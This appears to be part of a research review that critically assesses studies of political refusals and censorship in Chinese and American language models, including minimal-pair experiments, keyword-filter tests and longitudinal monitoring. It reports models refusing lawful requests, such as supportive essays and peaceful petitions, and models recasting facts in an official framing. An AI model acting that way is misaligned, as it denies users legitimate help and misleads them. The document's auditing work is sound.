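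These 72 cases are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they seem. The topic's words were in the question, so repeating them shows that the model processed the question, not that it knew the facts. A stock apology would also contain none of the words, so some of the 72 may be ordinary refusals. The baseline is small as well. If baseline topics had the same 11.1 percent rate, all 20 would still pass with probability

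0.889²⁰ ≈ 0.09.

The baseline questions also left out the words "in China", so they differed from the others in more than sensitivity.

Reasoning that contains the substance of an answer is much better evidence that the model knows it. In CrowdStrike's tests, for example, DeepSeek-R1 planned the code for Falun Gong in detail before refusing to write it. Reasoning that lacks the answer doesn't show that the model is ignorant, because a developer can also train a model to leave facts out of its reasoning.

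### Answers that a refusal count misses

The 12 blocked topics amount to 1.9 percent, while Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused 36 percent of their questions. The two figures come from different questions and different definitions of refusal. Pan and Xu counted apologies, but the 1.9 percent covers only errors and blank responses. Neither figure includes fluent answers that leave out the main point or replace it with an official version.

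Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, measured refusals separately from answers that promoted the Chinese government's official narrative. They tested nine models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, and collected 21,708 answers about politically sensitive pictures and subjects. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, assessed each answer on both measures. One answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

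The judge found refusals in 4.1 percent of the answers and official framing in 10.9 percent. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers with official framing. Even combined, three automatic detectors based on wording and length missed 83.5 percent of the official framing.

The difference matters most when an auditor tracks a company over time. The table shows four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models.

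| Model | Refusals (%) | Official framing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, though someone who counted only refusals would conclude that Alibaba had relaxed its restrictions. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect rise or fall would occur by chance with probability 2/24 ≈ 0.083. The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture.

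Judging official framing is harder than recognising a refusal. In a sample of 200 answers, pairs of human experts agreed about framing only 65 percent of the time. Claude found 44 percent of the cases that most of the experts had identified, and most of the experts agreed with 86 percent of the cases it flagged. The reported rates are therefore probably too low. The gap between Chinese and other models also depends on the judge. When Claude and GPT-5.5 labelled the same answers, the ratio was 3.2 with Claude and 1.6 with GPT-5.5.

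Omissions are easier to count but are weak evidence of suppression on their own. About 85 percent of the answers left out an expected fact or got something wrong, and the non-Chinese models did so more often than the Chinese ones. Most of the prompts only asked for a description of a picture, so a model could reasonably describe a man in front of tanks without explaining the events of 1989. Omissions suggest suppression only if they are more common than in comparable answers about subjects nobody wants to hide.

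Ignorance can make a model look less biased, because a model that doesn't recognise a dissident's face can't apply official framing to that person. On the same 52 subjects, official framing appeared in 36.5 percent of answers when the question named the subject and in 9.8 percent when the model saw only a picture.

### What origin can and can't explain

For official framing, the language of the question mattered about as much as the model's origin. Asking in Chinese raised the rate from 5.9 to 16.0 percent, and Chinese models had a rate of 12.9 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for non-Chinese models. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese than in English. In Pan and Xu's study, by contrast, origin mattered far more than language. Both results would fit if censored training text mainly slants answers and developers' own decisions mainly produce refusals, but the studies tested different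 models on different tasks. Yang and colleagues also note that the language effect could come from later training in Chinese rather than from the original training text.

Their comparison of sensitive and less sensitive pictures shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of measure. On sensitive pictures, Chinese models used official framing in 18.4 percent of answers and the others in 5.9 percent, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. On less sensitive pictures, the rates were 3.5 and 0.4 percent, a gap of about 3 points. The gap shrank, as it did in Pan and Xu's study, but the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about 3 to almost 10. The second ratio is unreliable because it depends on just two answers from non-Chinese models. Still, the shrinking gap is less decisive than it looks when one group starts near zero.

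"Chinese origin" also covers several possible causes: the law, the language of the training data, the developer's later training and any filter on its interface. Yang and colleagues ran downloaded models, so a company's external filter could not have affected their results. Pan and Xu used APIs, so filters may have caused some of the refusals they recorded.

The developer's nationality alone doesn't explain the results. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Meta's Llama, but it produced far fewer falsehoods than the original R1, even though DeepSeek released both. They suspect that the underlying Llama model was responsible.

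Deliberate restriction by Chinese developers is still the best explanation for the refusals. The gap is too large and too concentrated on sensitive subjects to be explained by general weakness, and American models that also learned from Chinese text rarely refused. The published rules also give the developers an obvious reason to restrict answers. The evidence that slanted answers are deliberate is much weaker, because Western models show a similar slant in Chinese.

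Even for refusals, a national average can't show how precisely a company targeted its restrictions. BaiChuan's 60 percent refusal rate could come from a careful list of forbidden subjects or from a crude rule that also blocked many harmless questions. It refused very few questions about Chinese leaders, policies and historical events, so it evidently didn't refuse every question about Chinese politics.

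## Experiments that change one feature of a request

If sensitive questions differ from the others in subject, wording and tone, researchers can't tell from refusal rates which difference a model is reacting to. Pan and Xu's comparison of sensitive and less sensitive questions has this problem. Researchers can reduce it by writing several versions of one request and changing a single feature each time. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* describes a large experiment of this kind on four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models that anyone can download.

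### 216 lawful requests

In each request, a self-described ordinary citizen asks for help. One version asks the model to help organise a lawful, peaceful petition in Beijing and Shanghai, to express residents' opposition to the Chinese government's recent election procedures. The researchers varied three features:

- **Place.** Beijing and Shanghai become Washington and Atlanta, or the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. "The Chinese government" becomes "the US government" or simply "the government".
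- **Activity.** The user either organises other people or researches and writes something alone.
- **Position.** The user either opposes the government's policy or supports it.

With 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage or rules on protest zones, that makes

3 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 216

requests. Another 12 are placebo requests about things like a charity book drive or outdoor yoga. (Some of the "invented" towns, such as Springfield, share their names with real American ones, so a model may take them for American.)

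The researchers sent every request to every model in a new conversation, and two AI reviewers classified the answers. Human coders checked a sample of 480 answers and found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3 percent for requests about China and 21.6 percent for requests about foreign countries. The table shows the results for the political requests in English.

| Version of the request | Refused by Chinese models (%) | Refused by American models (%) |
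|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Organising other people | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Writing alone | 32.6 | 0.5 |

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 27.1 percentage points when a request involved organising people and by 15.0 points when it involved opposing the government. A rule against criticism wouldn't explain why they refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in support of a government. Kimi offered a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

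The averages hide large differences between the four Chinese models:

| Model | Refused, China (%) | Refused, foreign (%) | Effect of organising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 | +19 |

All four models refused far more requests about China than about other countries, but whether a request involved organising made almost no difference to DeepSeek's refusals. Doubao accounted for 44 of the 69 refusals of requests about other countries.

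The published averages also limit how the effects of place and organising can combine. The Chinese models refused 248 of their 288 requests about China. Half of the 288 were organising requests, so even if the models refused every one of those, they must also have refused

248 − 144 = 104

of the 144 requests from people writing alone, or 72 percent. They refused only 141 such requests in total, which leaves at most 37 for foreign and invented places. Outside China, organising therefore raised the refusal rate by at least 27 points, from at most 13 percent to at least 40 percent.

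The researchers had expected organising to matter most for China. It can have added at most 28 points there, though the rate was already high and had little room to rise. Much of the organising effect may therefore be a reluctance to help mobilise people in any country.

### Could a list of place names explain it?

Changing the place in a request also changes its words, so the comparison changes both factors in the two-by-two test of word and subject at once. Every political request about China names two Chinese cities and contains the phrase "the Chinese government", none of which appear in the foreign version. A filter that matched any of these terms could produce the gap between China and other countries without recognising a political subject.

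The placebo requests help test whether the city names alone triggered refusals. Four of the 12 placebos name both Guangzhou and Wuhan, and two of those four involve organising volunteers. The researchers don't list refusals for individual placebos, but their regression results imply that the Chinese models refused only about 4 of 48 placebo requests. They therefore refused at most about 4 of the 16 requests that named the two cities, whereas a filter on either name would have blocked all 16.

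But none of the placebos mentions a government, so they can't rule out a filter on the phrase "the Chinese government". A better placebo would include that phrase in a harmless task, such as correcting the spelling in a sentence about the Chinese government's office hours.

The organising effect is evidence that neither kind of name filter fully explains the refusals. Both versions of a request name the same cities and the same government, so a name filter should treat them alike. This argument applies to Doubao, Qwen and Kimi but not to DeepSeek, which refused about equally often whether or not the user was organising anyone.

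Organising requests also have words of their own, such as "organize" and "recruiting", and half of them name an action that the version about writing alone leaves out. The writing version keeps the word for strikes, boycotts and petitions, as in "strike brief", but asks for an opinion piece, an essay or a community report in place of a protest, sit-in or assembly. If organising had the same effect in both groups of topics, a list of protest words would be an unlikely cause. The researchers have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

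The organising placebos also contain "organize" and "recruiting", and the models answered most of them. Organising raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points in the placebos and by 27 in the political requests. The 8 points are only two extra refusals among 24 requests, however. When the researchers treated the four models as the sample, the difference between the two effects had a p-value of 0.26, so chance could easily explain the difference.

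A filter could also block only requests that combine certain terms, such as "Chinese government" and "recruiting". Chinese search engines have many rules of this kind, and neither the placebos nor the requests about writing alone contain both terms. Filter error codes might have shown whether a filter was responsible, at least for Qwen, but the researchers counted filter blocks as refusals and don't report how many there were.

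### Asking the models to label the requests

The study's best evidence against a keyword filter comes from a check designed for another purpose. The Chinese models had refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. To find out whether the models couldn't distinguish criticism from organising or could but refused anyway, the researchers showed the four Chinese models all 228 requests in Chinese and asked them to label whether each one involved mobilising people. They used two wordings of the question.

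DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the political requests that involved no organising and all but one of those that did. (The paper calls the first group criticism, but the percentage is out of 648, or 3 models × 2 wordings × 108 requests, so it must also include supportive requests.) An inability to tell the two kinds of request apart therefore doesn't explain why these models refuse so much.

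Comparing 95.2 percent with 42 percent exaggerates the contrast, because the 42 percent includes Doubao and comes from requests in English. A fairer comparison matches each model's labels with its own refusals. The three models refused 20.6 percent of the requests they had labelled as not mobilising anyone. The researchers call this figure provisional, since it pairs Chinese labels with English refusals. It may also be too low, because it includes a rate of 7.9 percent for Kimi, whose other results imply that it refused at least 24 of the 108 requests about writing alone.

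The labelling results are evidence against a keyword filter on the input. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi each labelled all 432 political items without refusing any. Each labelling prompt contained the full request, including the cities, the government and the words about organising, so a keyword filter would have blocked it even though the task was harmless.

The researchers also ran the main experiment in Chinese with the same texts, and place and organising still affected refusals. A word-matching input filter is therefore a poor explanation for these three models' refusals in Chinese. An output filter could still explain them, because a plan for a petition might contain something forbidden even if a short label doesn't. The result may not hold in English, since Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese services blocked different questions in the two languages.

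Doubao, by contrast, refused to label 61 of the 72 prompts about organising in China, but only one of the 72 about writing alone there. Both sets of prompts name Chinese cities and the Chinese government, so mentioning them was not enough to trigger a refusal.

Doubao refused all 36 organising requests about China under at least one wording, but it answered 11 of them under the other. A fixed word list should have treated the same request the same way both times, unless one of the wordings itself contained a trigger word. A component that recognises the subject imperfectly is a better explanation. The researchers add that Doubao refused none of the 24 placebo prompts, but this is weaker support than it seems because only four of those prompts were about organising something in China.

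### The same words in a different country

Changing Ottawa to Dalian keeps nearly all of a request's wording but changes what the request would mean in practice. Someone who organises a campaign against the Chinese government risks arrest, even if the request describes the campaign as lawful. Some of the policies, such as voter-ID requirements and redistricting, come from electoral systems quite unlike China's. A model could therefore decline because of the risk to the user or because the request makes little sense, even if it has no rule against Chinese politics.

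The American models refused 22.9 percent of the political requests about China and none of those about foreign democracies. Chinese content rules are unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly all the refused requests were about organising, where the risk to the user is greatest, which suggests that this risk affects what the models refuse.

The requests about writing alone are therefore the most useful for comparing the two groups of models. Of the 144 about China, the American models refused at most two and the Chinese models refused at least 104. Half of the 144 supported the government, so even if the Chinese models refused all 72 critical requests, they also refused at least 32 of the 72 supportive ones. An essay in favour of the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy endangers neither its author nor the government. If the purpose is to suppress opposition, refusals of supportive requests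 are overblocking. They would be intended only if a company wanted its model to avoid such subjects altogether.

A separate test of the difference between countries was inconclusive. The researchers took 58 harmful political requests, on matters such as rigging elections and planning a coup, and 58 harmful requests with no political content. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7 and 94.3 percent. The gap between the countries was therefore

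(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4

points larger for political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produce a difference at least this large, which gives a p-value of 17/70 ≈ 0.243. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference falls to −0.9 points.

Even a clearer result from this test would have revealed little about censorship. Refusing to help plan a coup is an ordinary safety policy, and a low refusal rate on such requests isn't obviously a sign of openness.

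### Deflection in Chinese

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models were less likely to refuse openly. They deflected about 23 percent of political requests, compared with 2 percent in English, by giving heavily qualified help or steering the user towards official channels.

When the researchers counted only explicit refusals, the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese. Counting deflections as well raised the gap in Chinese to 32 points, so an auditor who looked only for refusals would have missed almost half of it. The effect of organising stayed close to 30 points and changed little when the researchers counted deflections.

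Even the larger figure is only about half the English gap, which is odd if the restrictions exist mainly for readers in China. Perhaps the models treat anyone who writes in Chinese as if they were in China, and so refuse more requests about foreign places too. The paper reports the gap but not the separate refusal rates in Chinese, so it is unclear whether the models refused fewer requests about China or more about other countries. The coding of the Chinese answers was also still preliminary.

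### Three explanations for the breadth

The Chinese models refuse much more than requests to organise, and inability is largely ruled out as the reason. The researchers still can't tell whether the cause is caution by developers, spillover from safety training or the training data.

Spillover could explain why models more often refuse requests that involve organising, even in Lyon or an invented town, but not why they refuse so much more about China. Training data could explain a difference between countries, since models learn from text that portrays protest in China as dangerous or leaves it out. It is a less convincing explanation for refusals to help with an essay praising the government, because such writing is common in state media. Developers' caution, the incentive behind collateral censorship, fits those refusals best. This is still an inference from behaviour, and more than one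 explanation could be true of the same model.

### Taking the harm out of a request

Yadav and colleagues tried to separate censorship from safety refusals by removing the harmful intent from requests. They began with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half from prompts about China that they had adapted to several countries. GPT-4o extracted the topics of each prompt, and the researchers inserted them into the question "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" They count a refusal as censorship because the question asks for nothing harmful.

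One experiment replaced a request to undermine the "One China" principle with a question about diplomatic strategies for Taiwan's international recognition. A model that refuses the second request probably isn't just following a general safety policy. But both requests contain the word "Taiwan", so a keyword filter for that word would block both, and the method would count this as censorship even if the filter also blocked harmless requests. To detect such a filter, auditors need a third request that contains the word without the sensitive topic, such as a request for a noodle soup recipe from Taiwan.

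Six of the seven models in the study are downloadable, so a company's external filter probably did not contribute to their refusals. However, training can also make a model react to a single word.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the highest rate of supposed censorship, 26.7 percent. However, 87 percent of its responses were irrelevant, made no sense or repeated the instructions, and the researchers left these failures out of the calculation. Complete refusals made up only 3.45 percent of all its responses, a smaller share than for Qwen 2.5 32B or GPT-4o. The rate therefore depends heavily on what the model would have done if it had understood the question.

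The result for DeepSeek is more informative because the model tested shares most of its origins with Llama 3.3 70B. It was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further, and it refused 11.8 percent of the topic questions, while Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.9 percent. DeepSeek's additional training is the likely source of the difference, but the comparison can't show whether that training taught the model to avoid subjects or only made it sensitive to certain words.

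### Factual claims that criticise China

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. A model might score well simply because it avoids politics, so the benchmark also includes two sets of 50 factual claims. One set is uncontroversial and includes, for example, the claim that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other is critical of China and includes claims about the Tiananmen crackdown and the detention of Uyghurs. The researchers requested a post about each claim in four ways, for a total of 200 prompts per set.

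A model was counted as complying only if it wrote a post that stated the claim at full strength. Softened posts counted as non-compliance, so this measure detects some deflections.

| Model | Complied, uncontroversial (%) | Complied, critical of China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
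| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

Kimi K3's compliance fell by 64 points. Its maker, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts at its interface with a content-filter error, which Quelle and colleagues describe as censorship by the provider rather than refusal by the model. The filter explains only part of the fall. Kimi complied with about 48 of the 200 prompts. Even if it would have complied with all 55 that Moonshot blocked, its rate would have been

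(48 + 55) / 200 ≈ 52 percent,

still 36 points below its rate for uncontroversial claims. Either the model itself or some less visible filter must account for the rest.

The total of 55 blocks is weak evidence that Moonshot's filter may have reacted to the instructions or the answers as well as the claims. If it matched only words in the claims, it should have blocked each claim in all four versions or in none, making the total a multiple of four. But a single failed request could also explain a total of 55 instead of 56.

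The researchers reached all the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, and still met Moonshot's filter. Spörer avoided that filter by using NanoGPT, so auditors need to check each intermediary separately.

The two sets of claims are far from minimal pairs. A statement about the Olympics differs from one about mass detention in more than its country, and a cautious model might avoid posting about any atrocity. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 18 points suggests that such caution exists outside China too. That drop is much too small to explain the ones at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Still, measuring this caution properly would have required equally serious claims about other countries. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, fell by only 7 points.

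*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* includes that kind of control, pairing 32 prompts about sensitive subjects in China with prompts of the same structure about other countries. One pair matches the killings at Tiananmen Square with the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970, and another matches the detention camps in Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China but not its counterpart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts.

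These pairs make a general avoidance of atrocities an unlikely explanation. However, "at least one" is a weak requirement when the researchers drew on 20 models, and the prompts still change the word along with the subject. A filter that blocked "Tiananmen" but not "Kent State" would pass the test.

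## Refusals by American models: differences between countries, interfaces and dates

American models sometimes refuse to criticize foreign governments even though no known American law requires them to, whereas China's published rules help explain why its chatbots refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models refuse to criticize a government more often when it punishes its critics. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the study, which included a Meta model.

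### Flyers and limericks about ten countries

In March 2026, the Board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. It asked for flyers criticising the authorities of a country where there was a protest, and for limericks satirising them. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each country, the Board used four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", a ruling institution and the government in general. It sent every request five times from an Australian internet address, so each model received

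2 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 200

requests for critical material about each group of countries.

The models refused 34 percent of these requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent about the permissive ones. The rate for China was 45 percent, according to Calvert (2026) in *Chilling Political Dissent*. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refused, permissive countries (%) | Refused, restrictive countries (%) |
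|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The gap remains without DeepSeek. If every model counts equally, the eight American models refused about 34 percent of requests about restrictive countries ((10 × 34 − 30 − 35) / 8) and about 16 percent of requests about permissive ones ((10 × 14 − 4 − 7) / 8).

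Ten countries are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The restrictive countries had five of the six highest refusal rates, and Taiwan had the fifth highest. Only two of the 252 ways to choose five countries out of ten would give a ranking at least this lopsided, so the probability of getting one by chance is about 0.8 percent.

The models refused some kinds of request about as often for the restrictive countries as for the others. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government, they refused 41 percent of the time for both groups. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, whatever the country. Any explanation therefore has to account for a difference that appears mainly when a user asks for critical material.

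### Law, safety, association or caution

The Board says it cannot determine the cause, but suggests a mixture of biases in the training data, effects of later training, and choices by companies worried about liability or government pressure. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor thinks inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

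The companies have offered no explanation. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that those the Associated Press contacted did not immediately reply. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta later declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

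The results for named leaders give the most detail. The table shows how many of five flyer requests each model refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
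| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models may refuse because they follow local law, even for users elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five flyers about Cambodia's king, and its reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. But a model's stated reasons are unreliable, and Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdogan even though Turkey enforces its laws against such criticism. A company-wide policy at Google is also unlikely to explain the refusals, because Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing.

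Concern for users' safety explains more. The flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia, so a model could reasonably assume that someone would hand out the flyers in Riyadh or Bangkok. Most models also refused flyers, which were meant for use at a protest, more often than limericks.

The opinion answers also suggest that safety is the explanation. When models said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Llama advised against protesting in restrictive countries, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting those governments, it advised against that too. A model trained to favour those governments should have recommended supporting them.

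Neither explanation accounts well for the results on Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan but only 7.5 percent about the other permissive countries, although a critic of Taiwan's president faces no comparable legal danger. An association learned from text fits better, since writing about Taiwan often concerns its dispute with China. Later training must also matter, or Google's two models would probably have behaved more alike.

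Separate evidence suggests that models absorb the effects of censorship in many countries. Osmonbekov describes an audit of 37 countries by Waight and colleagues, in which American models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. According to Tang, the researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots. The Board asked its questions in English, so this audit doesn't directly explain the Board's results.

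General caution about named leaders can't explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a flyer about Erdogan cited a rule that supposedly applied to political figures in every country, but the model wrote all the flyers about Trump and King Charles. General caution is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.2, which refused almost equally often for both groups. The Board didn't compare refusals for named leaders with those for offices and institutions, though it could do so with its existing data.

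Other comparisons would need new requests. Taken alone, each explanation makes the following predictions about flyers.

| Target of the flyer | Local law | Users' safety | Learned associations | Caution about leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Saudi government, for a protest in Sydney | Written | Written | Refused | Written |
| The government of an invented country that jails its critics | Refused | Refused | Written | Written |
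| The government of an invented country where criticism is legal but gangs attack protesters | Written | Refused | Written | Written |
| The named president of an invented free country | Written | Written | Written | Refused |

The first row matters most for the Board's conclusions. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about Saudi Arabia, but it never asked the models for a flyer for a protest in Australia. The invented countries are an imperfect test, because a model may have learned to be cautious about any country described as repressive.

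The answer also affects whether "censorship" is the right word. Yadav and colleagues use it only for refusals explicitly tied to suppressing politically sensitive content. A refusal meant to keep a protester in Bangkok out of prison doesn't clearly qualify, even though it still leaves the protester without the flyer.

### A sudden change on one subject

The Board tested its models in a single month, so it couldn't tell whether any refusals were new. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to track such changes. About every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. It uses the same version of each page every time, so edits to the pages can't affect the results.

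AI Watchman also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. Subjects that are sensitive in China were the category it flagged most, seemingly because a general filter for violence caught histories of rebellions and purges by accident, rather than because of political suppression. Violence was the most common reason for flagging, and the endpoint also flagged pages about police dramas and the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

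Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Its rates for related topics stayed fairly stable, as did the rates for GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint. A fault in AI Watchman or a general change in GPT-4.1 should have affected other subjects too, so the cause was probably specific to how GPT-4.1 handled these pages.

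Chance is harder to rule out. Each topic has at most ten pages, and AI Watchman normally sends each page once per round, so the rise may amount to four pages. If ten pages each have an independent 20 percent chance of refusal, the probability of six or more refusals is 0.006. That is small for one topic chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence against chance when the topic has the most striking change among 421. The researchers report no repeated tests of the Israel pages.

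They did repeat their tests after a similar rise for abortion. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two abortion pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-4.1 refused three shortly afterwards. The researchers then sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
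| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Never refused | 0 |

The repeats show that the refusals weren't isolated accidents, but the researchers had no equivalent set from before September. The page on anti-abortion movements provides some of the missing evidence. If GPT-4.1 had always refused it 75 percent of the time, the probability of even four consecutive answers would have been only 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.004, so its refusal rate probably rose.

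The reason for the increase is much less certain. The Texas legislature passed a bill against abortion medication on September 3, but OpenAI announced no related policy change, and Dai and colleagues call any connection speculative. Timing was stronger evidence when Weibo restricted a hospital's name just after Li Keqiang's death, because the hospital had little other reason to be sensitive, whereas abortion is often in the American news. GPT-5's responses also described the pages as containing dosages or dangerous procedures, so a stricter rule on medical instructions could have blocked them. Testing pages about other drugs and operations would help distinguish such a rule from one about abortion.

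### A new model that looks like a new policy

A change in refusal rates across all subjects needs a different interpretation. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 only 1.2 percent, with lower rates on almost every topic. AI Watchman's simulation of ChatGPT switches from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so its refusal rates for many subjects fall at once. Someone who looked at only one subject might think OpenAI had relaxed its policy on it.

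OpenAI had in fact said that GPT-5 would refuse less. But much of the measured fall may concern the length of the pages. About 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be roughly

3.9 × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2 percent and 1.2 × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1 percent,

so almost the entire difference disappears. Some of the length refusals may have had other causes, since GPT-4.1 refused a long page about the persecution of Uyghurs on these grounds, although the data contain more than 380 instances in which it repeated a longer article.

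GPT-5 also refused differently, so the researchers needed an almost completely new list of refusal phrases. It more often offered a summary, removed passages or stopped partway through. AI Watchman's refusal rate excludes such responses when they contain no explicit refusal, so a model can seem more permissive because it declines differently.

Auditors can distinguish the effect of a new model from changes over time by running the old and new models on the same dates. AI Watchman did this for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which showed that only GPT-4.1 changed on Israel. AI Watchman estimates that weekly monitoring would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in interface fees, and that repeating the queries enough to measure random variation could raise the cost a hundredfold.

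### The website, the developer interface and the judge

The Board accessed the models it tested through cloud services for developers and switched off those services' extra filters. The refusal rates it measured therefore describe the underlying models, although Tang presents them as the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot. The consumer website may refuse more or less often.

In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to ChatGPT with GPT-5, using both the website and the programming interface for each. Two of the researchers judged together which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or evasive. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs separately. The table leaves out pairs in which the judge saw no difference.

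| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: programming interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: programming interface stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges found the websites stricter, but they disagreed widely about how often. Claude's result for ChatGPT suggests a systematic difference, while the researchers' own judgements barely show one. For Gemini, the researchers saw a difference in only ten pairs. If neither interface were stricter overall, the website would still be stricter in at least six of those ten with probability 386/1,024 ≈ 0.38.

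A fourth judge, a classifier that labels each answer separately, reversed the result for Gemini. It labeled 89 percent of Gemini's answers from the programming interface as moderated, but only 78 percent of those from the website. For ChatGPT, the figures were 26 and 86 percent. The paper's conclusion that websites are consistently stricter is therefore too strong, at least for Gemini.

Most of the judges' disagreements were about what counts as moderation. In 54 percent of the cases with the sharpest disagreement, the answer contained both real information and a warning. One judge might treat the warning as a restriction and another as useful context. Deciding whether a model wrote a flyer is much easier, and the Oversight Board's automated labels matched human ones 97 percent of the time.

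Using several AI judges reduces dependence on any one. *Model Audit*, an update to the research on state media, uses six and randomises the order of the answers. But the judges can share a bias. When Lipphardt and colleagues compared judgements of whether pairs of Gemini answers were similar, GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the researchers.

Slant scores also depend on which answers auditors judge. *Cross-National Audit*, from the same update, excludes prompts that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so their slant scores cover quite different shares of the questions.

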